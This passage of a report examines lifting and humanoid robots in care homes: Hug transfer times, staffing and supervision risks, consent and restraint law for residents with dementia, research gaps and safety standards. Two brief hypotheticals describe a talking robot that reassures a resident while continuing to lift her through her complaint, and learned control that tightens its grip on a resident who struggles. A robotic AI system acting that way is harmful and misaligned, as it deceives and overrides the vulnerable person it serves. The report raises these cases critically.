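| Share of all transfers done with the Hug | 18% | 30% | 97% |

The 18% is 13 transfers out of 74. The paper's abstract gives it as 13%, apparently by mistaking the count for a percentage.

The new home's times varied so much that its improvement from 4.6 to 3.0 minutes could be due to chance. The gap between its second-week times and the experienced home's is less likely to be chance, but the two homes had different staff and residents, so practice may not explain all of it. Fetching the machine from the corridor and putting it back brought the experienced home's total to 2.4 minutes, while a transfer by hand usually takes less than one minute.

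Training in the new homes began with a one-hour session for the manager and several workers, led by the manufacturer's trainer. Staff at the experienced home thought new users needed at least two weeks to learn to use the machine safely. After six weeks, workers in the new homes had still not mastered the two positioning steps at the knees and thighs. A home that starts using the machine after a one-hour session will therefore rely in its first weeks on supervisors who are still learning to recognize a correct position.

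One home in Mitsubishi's guide always has someone responsible for robots on duty, and others put experienced and inexperienced users on the same shift. Of the 23 manufacturers that replied to the guide's survey, 19 said that homes making good use of their robots regularly contacted them with questions, and 15 said that such homes wrote their own manuals.

The Hug study also reports that the experienced home used the machine with a wider range of residents. Ten people used it across all the homes, six of them in the experienced one. Most could stay sitting but could not stand or walk, and five weighed over 50 kg. One man in the experienced home was almost completely bedridden but could hold on briefly, long enough for staff to change his bed pads. The researchers concluded that the ability to stay sitting was the main thing to look for. Skilled staff may well be able to lift people whom beginners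 should not, though six residents are too few to show where the limit lies. Workers also have less time to react if a lift goes wrong with someone who can hold on only briefly.

### Whether the Hug reduced two-person transfers

The study's claim that transfers by more than one worker fell significantly in the new home is harder to accept. Six transfers needed more than one worker in the second week, compared with 3.5 per resident in the fifth. But the total number of transfers also fell, from 74 to 29.5 per resident per week, and the paper does not explain why. If the six are out of all 74, the share needing more than one worker rose from 8% to 12%. The wording could also mean six of the 13 transfers with the Hug, in which case the two figures don't measure the same thing.

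Better evidence that one worker can manage comes from the experienced home, where staff working alone with a Hug carried out almost all the transfers. This shows that the arrangement can work for selected residents with trained staff, but there are no figures from before the home had the machine, so it is unclear whether the Hug reduced the number of workers needed.

The study counted transfers, minutes and workers, and asked staff for their opinions, but it did not measure injuries to residents. A 90-second transfer that bruised a resident under the arm would therefore have counted as a success. The researchers mention fall prevention as an improvement the machine may need before more people can use it.

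### The extra work that robots create

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion after seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, with an average age of 89. Most residents had dementia or a serious physical disability. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: the Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a small humanoid called Pepper, which led recreation sessions.

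Staff rejected the Hug, a lifting machine, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one worker felt that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". They rejected it even though over 80% of staff had back pain, according to Wright in an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. They were not against technology in general, since the home used tablets for its records and later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners.

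The robots also created work for staff, who had to move them around, start them up, clean and maintain them, explain them to residents repeatedly, and put them away. Staff also had to monitor them constantly during use, according to a passage from Wright's research quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* The manager decided that none of the three saved enough labour, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Wright's interviews with managers and staff at several other homes, and with robot companies, suggested that Sakura was not unusual and that homes had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

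The Hug study seems to contradict him. Every worker questioned in the experienced home felt that the machine had reduced the physical burden, as did every worker in the new homes after six weeks. The observers found no change in the amount or type of work in the new home. Most owners of transfer devices in the larger surveys described earlier were also positive.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what was measured and how the homes differed. A machine can reduce the strain on a worker's back and still add tasks. The new homes had two machines for two residents, so staff rarely had to fetch or share them, but that ratio would be far too expensive for a whole home. The experienced home was included in the study because it had kept using the Hug. Sakura gave it up after six weeks, when workers in the study's new homes were still learning to use it. At six weeks, only 57% of workers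 in the new homes felt they had enough mental capacity to spare during a transfer, compared with all eight in the experienced home. Workers who have to concentrate hard on the machine have less attention for the resident.

A rough calculation shows why Sakura's manager was unconvinced. Its staff carried out about 400 lifts a day. If one worker did each lift by hand in a minute, switching all of them to the Hug at the experienced home's 2.4 minutes would add

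400 × (2.4 − 1) = 560 minutes

or more than nine hours of work a day. The sum comes out very differently for a lift that takes two people. By hand it uses two minutes of working time, one for each worker, and the Hug uses 2.4. The machine almost breaks even, and the second worker is free to do something else. Homes therefore have a strong incentive to use lifting machines to replace the second worker, even though the wish for help with lifting is real. In a survey of 115 Korean nursing home workers reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), moving and transferring people came out as the heaviest burden of the job.

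### How long a resident would wait for help

The number of workers matters most when something fails. The guide and the Hug study do not report how long residents waited after a failure, so the times below are estimates. The estimates allow one minute for a free colleague to arrive, and two more minutes if the colleague must first leave another resident safely.

| Arrangement | Wait for the first pair of hands | Wait for a second pair of hands |
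|---|---|---|
| Two workers at each lift | A second or two | A second or two |
| One worker with one machine | A second or two | 1 to 3 minutes |
| One worker watching several machines | 1 to 3 minutes | 2 to 6 minutes |
| Remote operator, with staff elsewhere in the home | 1 to 3 minutes | 2 to 6 minutes |

With two workers, one can operate the machine while the other watches the resident and keeps a hand on her. They need to agree that either can stop the lift, or each may assume the other has noticed a problem. This arrangement gives the best protection but uses the most staff.

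A worker alone with one machine can steady the resident immediately but may not be able to get her down. A three-minute wait for a colleague would be hardest on someone half-standing in a stand-assist device. The guide also describes a near miss with a bath lift. The worker was concentrating on the controls and noticed only just before lowering the seat that the resident's arm was hanging down on the far side, where the seat could have trapped her hand against the tub. Mitsubishi points out that when a machine allows one worker to do a job that used to take two, one fewer person is checking for danger.

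It is already common for one worker to monitor several bed sensors. In the guide's example setup for a care home, an alert that arrives while a worker is helping someone else sounds again two minutes later. In one of the near misses, a worker responded to an alert and found that the resident had already fallen. The suggested cause was that staff were not organised so that someone could always go at once. The failure of a lifting machine is more dangerous than that of a sensor, because it can leave a resident hanging in the air, while a resident whose sensor fails is no worse off than she would be without one.

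A worker who watches several lifts on screens may miss a fault or be too far away to help. Suppose the worker looks at four lifts in turn for five seconds each, so each goes unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. If a strap slips for ten seconds before it comes off, there is a 25% chance that the worker never sees it slipping. A worker who does see it may be several rooms away from the resident. Sharing a worker between machines is therefore reasonable only if each machine can stop by itself and hold the resident safely until someone comes.

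A remote operator may be able to take over the controls within seconds, but cannot put a hand behind the resident's back. The expert operator in the AIREC experiments was too slow to stop the mannequin slipping, and an operator in another building would also have to cope with connection delays. If the connection failed, the robot would have to support the resident on its own. Remote operators might replace the person driving the robot, but someone still has to be at the bedside. Homes will be strongly tempted to do without that person, since Japan already lets some of them employ fewer staff if they use technology.

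### Why a worker who rarely intervenes does so late

Even a worker standing next to the machine can't prevent every fall. If a support suddenly gives way, the resident's hips drop half a metre in about a third of a second, assuming free fall. Nobody can react quickly enough to catch her unless they are already holding her. Supervision is much more useful when trouble develops slowly, as when a strap creeps along its hook or a resident's grip weakens, although these early signs are also the easiest to dismiss.

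Suppose something looks slightly wrong in one transfer in 50, but only one transfer in 2,000 would injure the resident if the worker did nothing. Then 39 out of 40 warning signs are harmless. A worker who has stopped the machine for several of them, with other residents waiting, will learn to wait until a problem is obvious, and the habit will grow stronger each time nothing happens. At 20 transfers a day, the worker would face a real emergency only about once in 100 working days, and by then may be slow to recognise it.

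A machine can also take away the cues and practice that help workers react. If a machine supports the resident's knees, the worker may no longer feel the resident's legs weaken. The German care workers who seldom wore their back supports forgot how to use the buttons. Both examples come from care work, but neither measures how much more slowly people react as emergencies become rarer.

Mitsubishi warns against over-reliance in its ten points for safe use. It tells homes not to expect too much from a machine, use it for tasks it can't do, or exaggerate its benefits to residents. It also warns that experienced operators can make mistakes because they assume they know what to do, and suggests that they reread the manual regularly and check each other's work. This is good advice, but it mostly concerns what staff believe about the machine. A worker who knows that a lift may fail can still stop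 watching it closely after many smooth transfers.

Design can help with this. For example, the hold-down button on the powered bed and wheelchair pauses the transfer if the worker walks away to answer a call bell. Regular practice would help too. Mitsubishi suggests checking buttons, sensors and alarms about every three months, and staff could also practise stopping the machine and lowering a colleague by hand during these checks.

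A home that wants to go from two workers per transfer to one could first record how often the second worker steps in. Even at one transfer in 200, a 50-resident home with 146,000 transfers a year would lose about 730 interventions annually.

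## Consent and trust when the user has dementia

Either a worker or a resident can stop a transfer. The resident may say no, push the machine away or hold on to the bed, but if she has dementia, she may not be able to explain why. Staff then have to work out whether she is refusing, frightened, in pain or trying to help, and whether they may carry on.

### Capacity for one decision at one time

Care staff need an adult's permission to move them. Sefton Council, a local authority in north-west England, lists helping someone into or out of bed or the bath among the everyday tasks that require consent. Consent is valid only if the person has capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time.

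In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. Staff must assume that a resident has capacity until the evidence makes it more likely than not that she lacks it, and a diagnosis of dementia does not settle the question. She lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of these things:

- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable results of saying yes, saying no or not deciding
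- remember it for long enough to decide
- weigh it up
- communicate her choice, not necessarily in words.

To consent to a single lift, a woman with dementia needs to understand only a few facts. The machine will hold her under the arms and take her to the chair. If she stays in bed, someone can bring her breakfast, but her heels may get sore. She doesn't need to know how the motor works or still remember the conversation at lunchtime.

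Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* describes a person with advanced dementia who can choose what to eat but can't decide whether to refuse resuscitation. Similarly, a resident may be able to decide whether to get up now but not whether a robot should do all her transfers for the next six months. Her capacity can also change from day to day, because an infection or a bad night can leave her much more confused.

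Before concluding that someone with dementia can't decide, staff must take all practicable steps to help them do so. If the decision is about using a lifting machine, a worker could let the person touch it and watch it lift a colleague. It also helps to ask separately whether the person wants to get up and whether they mind the machine, since a single "no" could answer either question. NICE, which writes guidance for health and social care in England, warns that supporting a decision does not mean trying to persuade or coerce someone, though a worker who has to get 15 people up before breakfast will find that hard to remember.

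### Who decides if she cannot

If a resident lacks capacity for a decision, someone else has to make it in her best interests. Being next of kin does not in itself give a person the power to consent for her, though many families assume it does. Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007), the decision-maker for most everyday care is the carer most directly involved, which in a care home usually means the worker at the bedside. Parts of the Code are out of date, and 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a set of barristers, advises professionals to depart from it where later case law has superseded it.

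If the mother, while still able to, gave her daughter a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare, the daughter does have the power to decide. This covers only decisions her mother can no longer make, and the daughter must act in her mother's best interests. Staff lose their legal protection if they go against a decision she has made within her authority. A court can appoint a deputy with similar powers.

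Without that protection, moving someone without consent could lead to a claim for battery or a charge of assault. The protection applies if the worker has taken reasonable steps to check the resident's capacity, and reasonably believes that the resident lacks capacity and that the lift is in her best interests. It does not cover negligence, such as attaching a sling carelessly.

To work out a person's best interests, the decision-maker has to consider that person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for her. Her behaviour counts as evidence of what she wants, but her wishes do not automatically decide the matter. In one of the Code's examples, a young man with severe learning disabilities has dirt in a cut and pushes away a tetanus injection. He can't understand the risk of infection, so the doctor may ask a nurse to restrain him if necessary. Forcing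 someone into a lifting robot is harder to justify, because there is usually another way to get a person out of bed, whereas the vaccine has no substitute.

People can also leave instructions while they are well. An advance decision to refuse medical treatment is binding if it is valid and applies to the circumstances. But people can't use one to refuse basic care, such as being kept clean, or to demand a particular treatment. A note such as "no robots" or "I would rather a machine washed me than a stranger" would therefore probably not bind the home as an advance decision. Staff would still have to consider it, and it deserves a lot of weight when they can provide the same care in another way.

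Japan's adult guardianship system is less closely tied to individual decisions. A family court can appoint a guardian for someone with dementia, and under the existing system this support ends only if the person regains the ability to make decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Govt Adopts Bill to Overhaul Japan's Guardianship System* (2026). On 17 June 2026, parliament passed a reform that will let people opt out of support, as Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* reported. It will also make guardians easier to replace. The government's bill allowed up to 30 months for the new system to take effect, according to Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026).

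In Japan, a guardian can sign a contract with a care home but has no general power to consent to medical treatment, so staff often ask relatives instead. Health ministry guidance from 2018 tells staff to help people with dementia form and express their own wishes, but Japan has no equivalent of the English statute that requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision. Japanese care workers therefore have less law to consult than English ones when a daughter agrees to something and her mother pulls away.

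### The care plan, the lift and the camera

A family that signs one form for "the robot" may be agreeing to three different things.

| Decision | How long it lasts | Who decides in England if she can't | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including the robot in her care plan | Until the next review | An attorney or deputy with authority, otherwise the care team after consulting the family | A change in her health, or repeated distress |
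| Doing this lift now | A few minutes | Usually the worker beside her, within the care plan | A word, a push or a grip on the rail |
| Recording and sharing data | As long as the recordings exist | The same people, but data protection law also applies | A new use, or a new person with access |

Even if a user with dementia lacks the capacity to consent, her agreement or refusal each time the robot is used, known as assent or dissent, still matters. Her care plan is a prediction that the robot will suit her, and it can't establish whether she is willing to use it on a particular morning.

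Cameras need a separate decision because a robot may film a user half-dressed, along with her room-mate and visitors. Using live images to find her shoulders, then deleting the images, helps with her care. Keeping the images for a month could help explain an accident. Sending them to the manufacturer to train its software mainly benefits the manufacturer, so it is difficult to defend as in her best interests. The family should also know whether a remote operator can see her.

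Some families do not want cameras at all. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that researchers in a University of New Hampshire project, which puts reminder robots in the homes of people with dementia, are looking at alternatives such as wearable devices. A wearable sensor might replace a camera that checks whether someone has got up, but it would be much less useful to a robot arm that has to locate the person's armpit.

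### A resident who grips the bed rail

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease can no longer stand up alone. Her daughter, who holds a power of attorney for her mother's welfare, has agreed to the use of a lifting robot after seeing a demonstration. When the robot rolls up to the bed, the mother grips the bed rail.

If a user with dementia is holding the bed rail, the worker should stop the robot before it touches her. If the robot is already lifting her at 5 cm per second and the worker takes 1.5 seconds to react, her shoulder will move 7.5 cm away from the hand gripping the rail. A force sensor would detect the pull only once her arm was taut. It would be safer if the robot could not start a lift until the worker confirmed that both of the user's hands were free. If she grabs the rail after her hips have left the mattress, the worker needs to be able to stop the robot safely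 and then return her slowly to the bed, without prising her fingers open.

Next, the worker moves the robot back and tries to find out what the user's grip means. She may be refusing, have a sore shoulder, or feel as if she is about to fall. She may also be trying to help, because for years staff have told her to hold the rail when she gets up. The worker will learn more by asking "Does something hurt?" and watching whether the user relaxes once the robot has gone than by explaining the robot again.

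If she can understand the choice this morning and doesn't want the robot, the decision is hers. Her daughter's agreement has no effect, because the power of attorney doesn't cover decisions her mother can make herself. If the mother lacks capacity, the worker must decide whether this lift is in her best interests, while following any decisions her daughter has made. The daughter has allowed staff to use the robot but hasn't ordered them to use it every time, and an attorney can't authorise force except under the strict conditions for restraint described below.

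The worker could then try the following, roughly in this order:

1. Leave her in bed for ten minutes if nothing is urgent, and come back without the robot in view.
2. Ask a colleague she knows well to sit with her and offer the transfer again.
3. Use the hoist or stand-assist device she is used to, if it suits her and she accepts it.
4. Care for her in bed and bring her breakfast there.

A person with dementia who is afraid of being lifted by a robot may be just as afraid of hanging in a sling, so a hoist isn't necessarily gentler. If she is lying in a wet bed and her skin is breaking down, staff can't wait all morning, but they may be able to change the bedding by rolling her from side to side instead of lifting her.

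Afterwards the worker records what the resident did with her hands and face, what the robot was doing and what helped. "Refused care" is too vague to help the next shift. If she grips the rail three mornings in a row, the prediction in the care plan was wrong, and the home should review it with her daughter. If she accepts the robot from one worker but not from another, the problem may be how staff introduce it.

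### When holding someone becomes restraint

Under the Act, a person restrains someone by using or threatening force to do something she resists, or by restricting her freedom of movement, whether or not she resists. The second part is very broad. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of putting a seat belt on someone in a car, so a sling or a belt on a stand-assist device probably counts too when the user lacks capacity.

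Restraint of this kind can be lawful only if the worker reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. According to the Code, staff must not use restraint just to make a task easier, and when they do need it, they should use the least force for the shortest time. The table shows how these rules apply to some likely situations.

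| Situation | Is it restraint? | Can staff justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sling supports a calm resident for a two-minute transfer | Probably | Usually, because she would fall without it |
| A robot keeps lifting while she pulls away | Yes | Rarely, if there is another way to move her or she can wait |
| A powered walker turns her away from the front door | Probably, even if she doesn't notice | Perhaps, if the road outside is dangerous and there is no gentler option |
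| Staff leave her in a stand-assist device so that she can't wander off | Yes | No, if it is for the convenience of staff |

A machine can make it easier for a care worker to use force without noticing, because the worker may not feel a resident's resistance when pressing a button, as they can when pulling on her arm.

Learned control could make this worse, because a program like AIREC's, which learned to tighten its hold during simulated spasms, might do the same when a resident struggles to get away. The robot would then be using force against her resistance. Her intention would matter legally, but the robot has no obvious way to detect it. Until engineers can show that a robot can reliably distinguish a spasm from a struggle, a worker has to make that judgement, and the robot has to respond by lowering her safely rather than letting go.

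Japan's care insurance rules prohibit physical restraint except in an emergency, when the danger is serious and immediate, there is no alternative, and the restraint is temporary. Official examples of restraint include belts that stop someone from getting out of a wheelchair. A care home would struggle to meet these conditions if it used a robot on a resident who resisted every morning, because routine daily use is unlikely to count as an emergency. The use of monitoring robots in Japanese homes was associated with less restraint, but devices such as bed sensors don't hold residents, so this finding may not apply to robots that do.

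Deprivation of liberty is more serious than restraint, and in June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed the test for it. Since 2014 the test had been whether someone was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that courts must now consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. A person can also consent to living under restrictions if she has a basic grasp of her situation and shows that she accepts it, even if she understands less than the Mental Capacity Act requires.

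A robot transfer lasting a few minutes is unlikely to be a deprivation of liberty in itself, but how the resident reacts to it can be evidence about her wider situation. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists pushing staff away during care as a possible sign of objection. It also states that compliance is not automatically consent, because someone may be sedated, afraid of the consequences or worried about being a burden. For example, a resident who stops gripping the rail after starting a new sedative has not necessarily accepted the robot.

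Care homes could easily misapply the ruling to lifting. England's care regulator, CQC (2026), points out that the new idea of valid consent does not apply to consent to care and treatment. A home therefore can't argue that a resident who seems happy living there has agreed to be lifted by its machines.

The judges thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's views because some people can't express theirs, but three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects far fewer formal authorisations in the long term. These bring outside assessors into a home, so fewer independent people will probably see how staff use a robot on a resident who can't complain.

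### What studies have found

There is hardly any evidence on how people with dementia respond when a robot lifts or washes them. *What contribution do robots make to the care of older people?* (Samuel, Correa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 publications, with a total of 1,747 participants, on robots that help older people with daily tasks. Most of the studies were pilots whose participants had no identified cognitive impairment. None of the six groups of robots included machines for transferring people, and the "lifting" group was for carrying objects.

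Acceptance was lower among people with mild cognitive impairment, which is less severe than dementia. In two studies of robots for shopping, participants with mild impairment made significantly more errors, took longer and needed extra help. These results suggest that a resident with dementia may have trouble operating a stop button or remembering a voice command. The tasks involved using a screen, so the results don't predict how someone would react to being touched.

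Four studies with 88 participants looked at robots for showering or bathing. Three used a seat with a mechanical arm, and in all three, older people felt more independent. In the fourth, the person lay down and the machine helped move them into a washing cylinder. Samuel and colleagues do not report how often anyone with dementia became distressed or refused.

Another large review, *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023), included 69 studies in homes for older people but excluded walkers and transfer devices because they did not fit the definition of a robot. Only 18 of the studies considered the setting in which care took place, and 48 collected data only from the people receiving care. Such data could show that a resident was upset but not that the worker was in a hurry.

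Most of the trials of individual machines described earlier used mannequins or healthy adults, or restricted entry by mental state, so they do not fill the gap. The accounts of Sakura, the home that rejected the Hug, do not include the number of residents who resisted it.

The law gives researchers one reason to exclude people with dementia. In England and Wales, researchers can include someone who lacks capacity only if the study would be less effective if limited to people who can consent. They must also stop anything the person appears to object to, unless it protects them from harm or relieves pain or discomfort. In a trial, the robot should therefore normally not lift a resident who grips the rail in apparent objection, even if her daughter supports the research. These protections are reasonable, but if researchers exclude everyone with dementia, care homes end up trying the robots on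 them outside any study.

Two American projects do include people with dementia, but neither involves lifting. UC Davis is following up to 25 residents of a memory-care unit near Sacramento for a year as they live alongside Abi, a humanoid that talks, sings and plays simple games. On the first day, some residents leaned forward to answer the robot, while others watched quietly and cautiously. The researchers are observing ordinary life and have no comparison group, so they can't tell what the residents' mood would have been without Abi.

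The New Hampshire robot moves around people's homes by itself and gives reminders and safety alerts. Its pilot covers five families for about six months each. One man liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he felt he already knew what to do. His reaction shows that someone's first agreement to a robot may not last, even for a spoken reminder.

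Some findings from these projects could apply to lifting machines, such as whether residents recognise a robot after several months or find its voice frightening. Residents' willingness to be near a companion robot would be much weaker evidence that they would accept being lifted by a machine. A resident who dislikes Abi's singing can look away or leave, which she can't do when she is halfway out of bed in a robot's arms. She may also be undressed and in pain, and she has to trust the robot with her weight, which she never has to do with a companion robot.

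A study of robot lifting would need to record how severe each person's dementia was and what they did before, during and after each transfer, including transfers that staff abandoned because the person refused. It would also need the same records for hoist transfers, because a robot that caused distress in six of every 100 transfers would look bad on its own even if the hoist caused distress in 12.

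### Trust that matches what the machine can do

Trust in a machine is useful when it matches the machine's reliability. A resident may trust a lift too little and fight it when it is safe, or trust it too much and relax completely when she needs to hold on. A general safety figure is not enough to judge whether her trust is appropriate, because the machine's reliability depends partly on her.

Suppose a stand-assist device drops one person in 100,000 lifts if they hold on, but one in 100 if they let go halfway. A resident with dementia forgets to hold on in one lift out of 200. Her risk per lift is:

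(199/200 × 1/100,000) + (1/200 × 1/100) ≈ 0.00006

That is about one fall in 17,000 lifts, six times the risk for someone who always holds on. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good record with other residents can mislead staff about her risk. A machine that holds her securely without her help might deserve more trust, but it would also be harder for her to get out of.

Most people learn to trust a lift by using it many times. A resident who forgets each transfer may find the machine unfamiliar every time. She may also stay afraid of it after forgetting the painful transfer that caused the fear, in which case her refusal is based on real experience even though she can't describe it. Staff can make the machine more familiar by keeping the worker, the words and the sequence of steps the same each time. They shouldn't assume she is used to it just because she has been using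 it for a month.

During a transfer, a person with dementia may forget what the robot is. She may hit out if she thinks its padded arms belong to an intruder, or try to stand up if she thinks she is in an armchair. A care worker can keep talking to her and stay where she can see them, but even a five-second reminder may come too late. This is a good reason to prefer short, slow transfers with an easy way back to the bed.

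A human-like appearance could reduce or increase fear in a resident with dementia, and it could make her expect abilities that the robot lacks. If the robot has a face and a friendly voice, she may tell it that her arm hurts and reasonably expect it to stop. A robot that answers "You're doing very well" and keeps lifting would be both dangerous and deceptive. RIKEN's Robear had a bear's face, which did not suggest a human nurse, but this report has no evidence on whether residents with dementia found it easier to accept. Any lifting robot that talks should respond to "stop", "ow" and a cry of fear, and staff should test this in the resident's own language and accent.

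Hiding a robot's limits may not make people trust it. Samuel and colleagues describe a study of a robot that brought older people water and reminded them to drink. Participants were satisfied with the robot overall but had little trust in it because observers had to intervene so much. Their low trust seems reasonable. A resident with dementia may not notice how often a worker has to correct a robot, so staff and relatives have to notice for her, but staff can also come to rely on the robot too much.

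### Human contact, dignity and privacy

For some residents, a transfer is one of the few times in the day when someone talks to them. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that even a floor-cleaning robot could take away a visit from a human cleaner. They also objected to robots that comfort people by making them falsely believe that the robot cares about them.

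Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the Robots*, shared the concern about human contact and added that people may feel like objects if machines lift and move them without consulting them. They accepted that robots could also give older people more independence. Their argument about objectification does not depend on deception, because a resident may know that a machine is moving her and still feel like an object.

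One reply is that robots could free workers to spend more time with residents. Care staff in one of the studies reviewed by Samuel and colleagues expected this if robots handed out meals and helped with drinks. This is plausible, but a home could just as easily give each worker another five people to get up, or employ fewer workers. A home could test the claim by timing how long staff spend talking with each resident before and after the robot arrives. A worker who holds a resident's hand while a machine takes her weight may also offer her more company than a rushed worker who hauls her up without a word.

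The strongest case for machines in intimate care is that some people would rather not have another person wash them. Older people in the shower studies felt more independent, while robots for other tasks raised worries about losing contact with carers. Samuel and colleagues suggest that this may be because washing is so intimate. Another study in their review quotes a woman whose husband often apologised for repeatedly asking her to do the same small jobs. She thought a robot could ease the strain. Someone who hates asking for help to use the toilet might feel the same way.

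For a resident with dementia, gains in independence and privacy depend on how the machine works. Controlling a shower arm with gestures can make someone feel independent, but much less so if she forgets the gestures and a worker has to press the buttons. She gains little privacy if a camera records her or a remote operator watches, and being alone with the machine doesn't benefit her if it frightens her. Her earlier views can help staff decide what to offer. A woman who always disliked being touched by strangers may prefer the machine, while another may have loved having her hair washed by someone who chatted to her.

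## Whether care homes should adopt humanoids first or wait

Letting a humanoid carry trays would be a modest experiment for a care home, but letting it lift residents would be a serious risk. A care home that did either now would be an early adopter. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work in 2025, less than 3% of the professional service robots sold that year. The federation says most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

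### What humanoids do in care now

*Successful robot trial of smart eldercare* (Li, 2026) describes a centre for older people that opened on the southern outskirts of Beijing in March 2026. It is partly a community centre, partly a nursing home and partly a showroom for robots. One exhibit was a life-size humanoid modelled on the Song dynasty poet Su Dongpo, which cost more than 600,000 yuan (about $87,000). It recited verse and chatted about food, and nothing in the account suggests that it touched anyone. One 80-year-old visitor was delighted when it told him how to cook Dongpo pork and composed a poem with him. But the centre's operator, Han Xin, found that most people tried it once and lost interest, because they cared about health, rehabilitation and daily living. Staff removed the robot after a few days because almost nobody used it.

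The robots that touch people at the Beijing centre are massage machines with silicone-tipped arms, not humanoids. All three are booked up every day, and one therapist can supervise three or four at once, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing facility successfully conducts robot trial of smart eldercare* (2026). Their popularity shows that many older people will accept being touched by a machine. But the visitors in these accounts had travelled to the centre and chosen a massage, and they could ask the robot to press more lightly. A resident who can't stand and doesn't understand what is happening is in a very different position. The centre's robot supplier said that visitors most often ask for robots that involve close contact, but that these are not yet widely used because developers are most cautious about physical assistance.

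China also has a 9,600-square-metre training centre for elderly care robots in Qingdao, described in Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Human trainers guide robots through grasping objects, keeping their balance and turning switches, and record every attempt. One robot folds sweaters and another practises carrying plates. Forty-five companies have placed 210 products there, including some for delivering medication and keeping people company. Xinhua mentions no robot there that lifts or washes anyone. China's Ministry of Civil Affairs nevertheless called in January 2026 for the wide adoption of humanoids and other technologies, and it wants products that help with feeding, dressing, hygiene and mobility.

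In an early trial at a local nursing home, a resident asked a smart bed in thick dialect to let them lean back for a bit. The bed did not move because it recognised only standard commands, and the manufacturer then rebuilt its language software. The same failure would be more dangerous in a robot that lifts people, because it would keep lifting if it did not understand "stop".

In Japan, Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private nursing homes, has been testing a humanoid called cinnamon 1 since July 2026. The robot walks on two legs and is about 170 cm tall. It can already patrol, and its maker, donut robotics, plans to have it respond when residents press the nurse-call button, according to the company's press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). The release describes no physical contact with residents. It reports that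 residents have responded positively but gives no numbers.

A robot that answers calls without touching residents would help someone who wants the curtains closed. If a resident needs the toilet, the robot can only pass the message on, and she could wait longer if staff assume it is dealing with her. Charm Care is also buying 300 million yen of donut robotics shares. The same sum would buy about 290 Hug stand-assist devices, or nearly three for each of its homes, and these can already help people out of bed. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Charm Care may get its money back from the shares.

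The research literature is mostly older and covers gentler uses. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025, 15 of them in long-term care facilities. Social interaction was a main function of the robot in 23 of the 59. The review's opening examples don't involve handling anyone's body. Researchers have used Pepper for cognitive training, moving objects and conversation, and Nao for health education.

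Encouragingly, 49 of the studies in the review took place in real-world settings and 27 included people with cognitive impairment. But 34 had 25 participants or fewer, and only four were randomised controlled trials. Cui and colleagues drew four themes from the studies: effects and experiences, preferences, barriers to adoption, and factors that shape the results. None of these covers how often the robots hurt anyone, and a study in which Pepper leads a quiz would provide little evidence about that.

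The robots furthest along in private homes also need a lot of help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an evaluation by the company Figure AI in which its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure counted a run as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. Another company, 1X, sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by an expert for chores the robot can't yet do alone.

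### The rules in December 2026

The main safety standard for robots that work near people outside factories is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It dates from 2014, before the present wave of humanoids, and a revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace it. ISO is also drafting a separate standard for robots that have to balance. The table shows the progress of these standards and the main European laws.

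| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Current until the revision replaces it | Personal care robots |
| ISO 13482, revised | Final draft registered on 24 July 2025 and still in the approval phase in June 2026 | Service robots, including conditions for physical contact, but not medical uses |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft under review in June 2026 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces |
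| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027 | Machines sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk |

The new standard for balancing robots won't solve the problem for care homes because it is written for industrial environments. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It also doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which would rule out a humanoid that someone drives from another room. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, one of the companies helping to write the standard, explains that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline,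 so even this industrial version may not appear until the middle of 2028.

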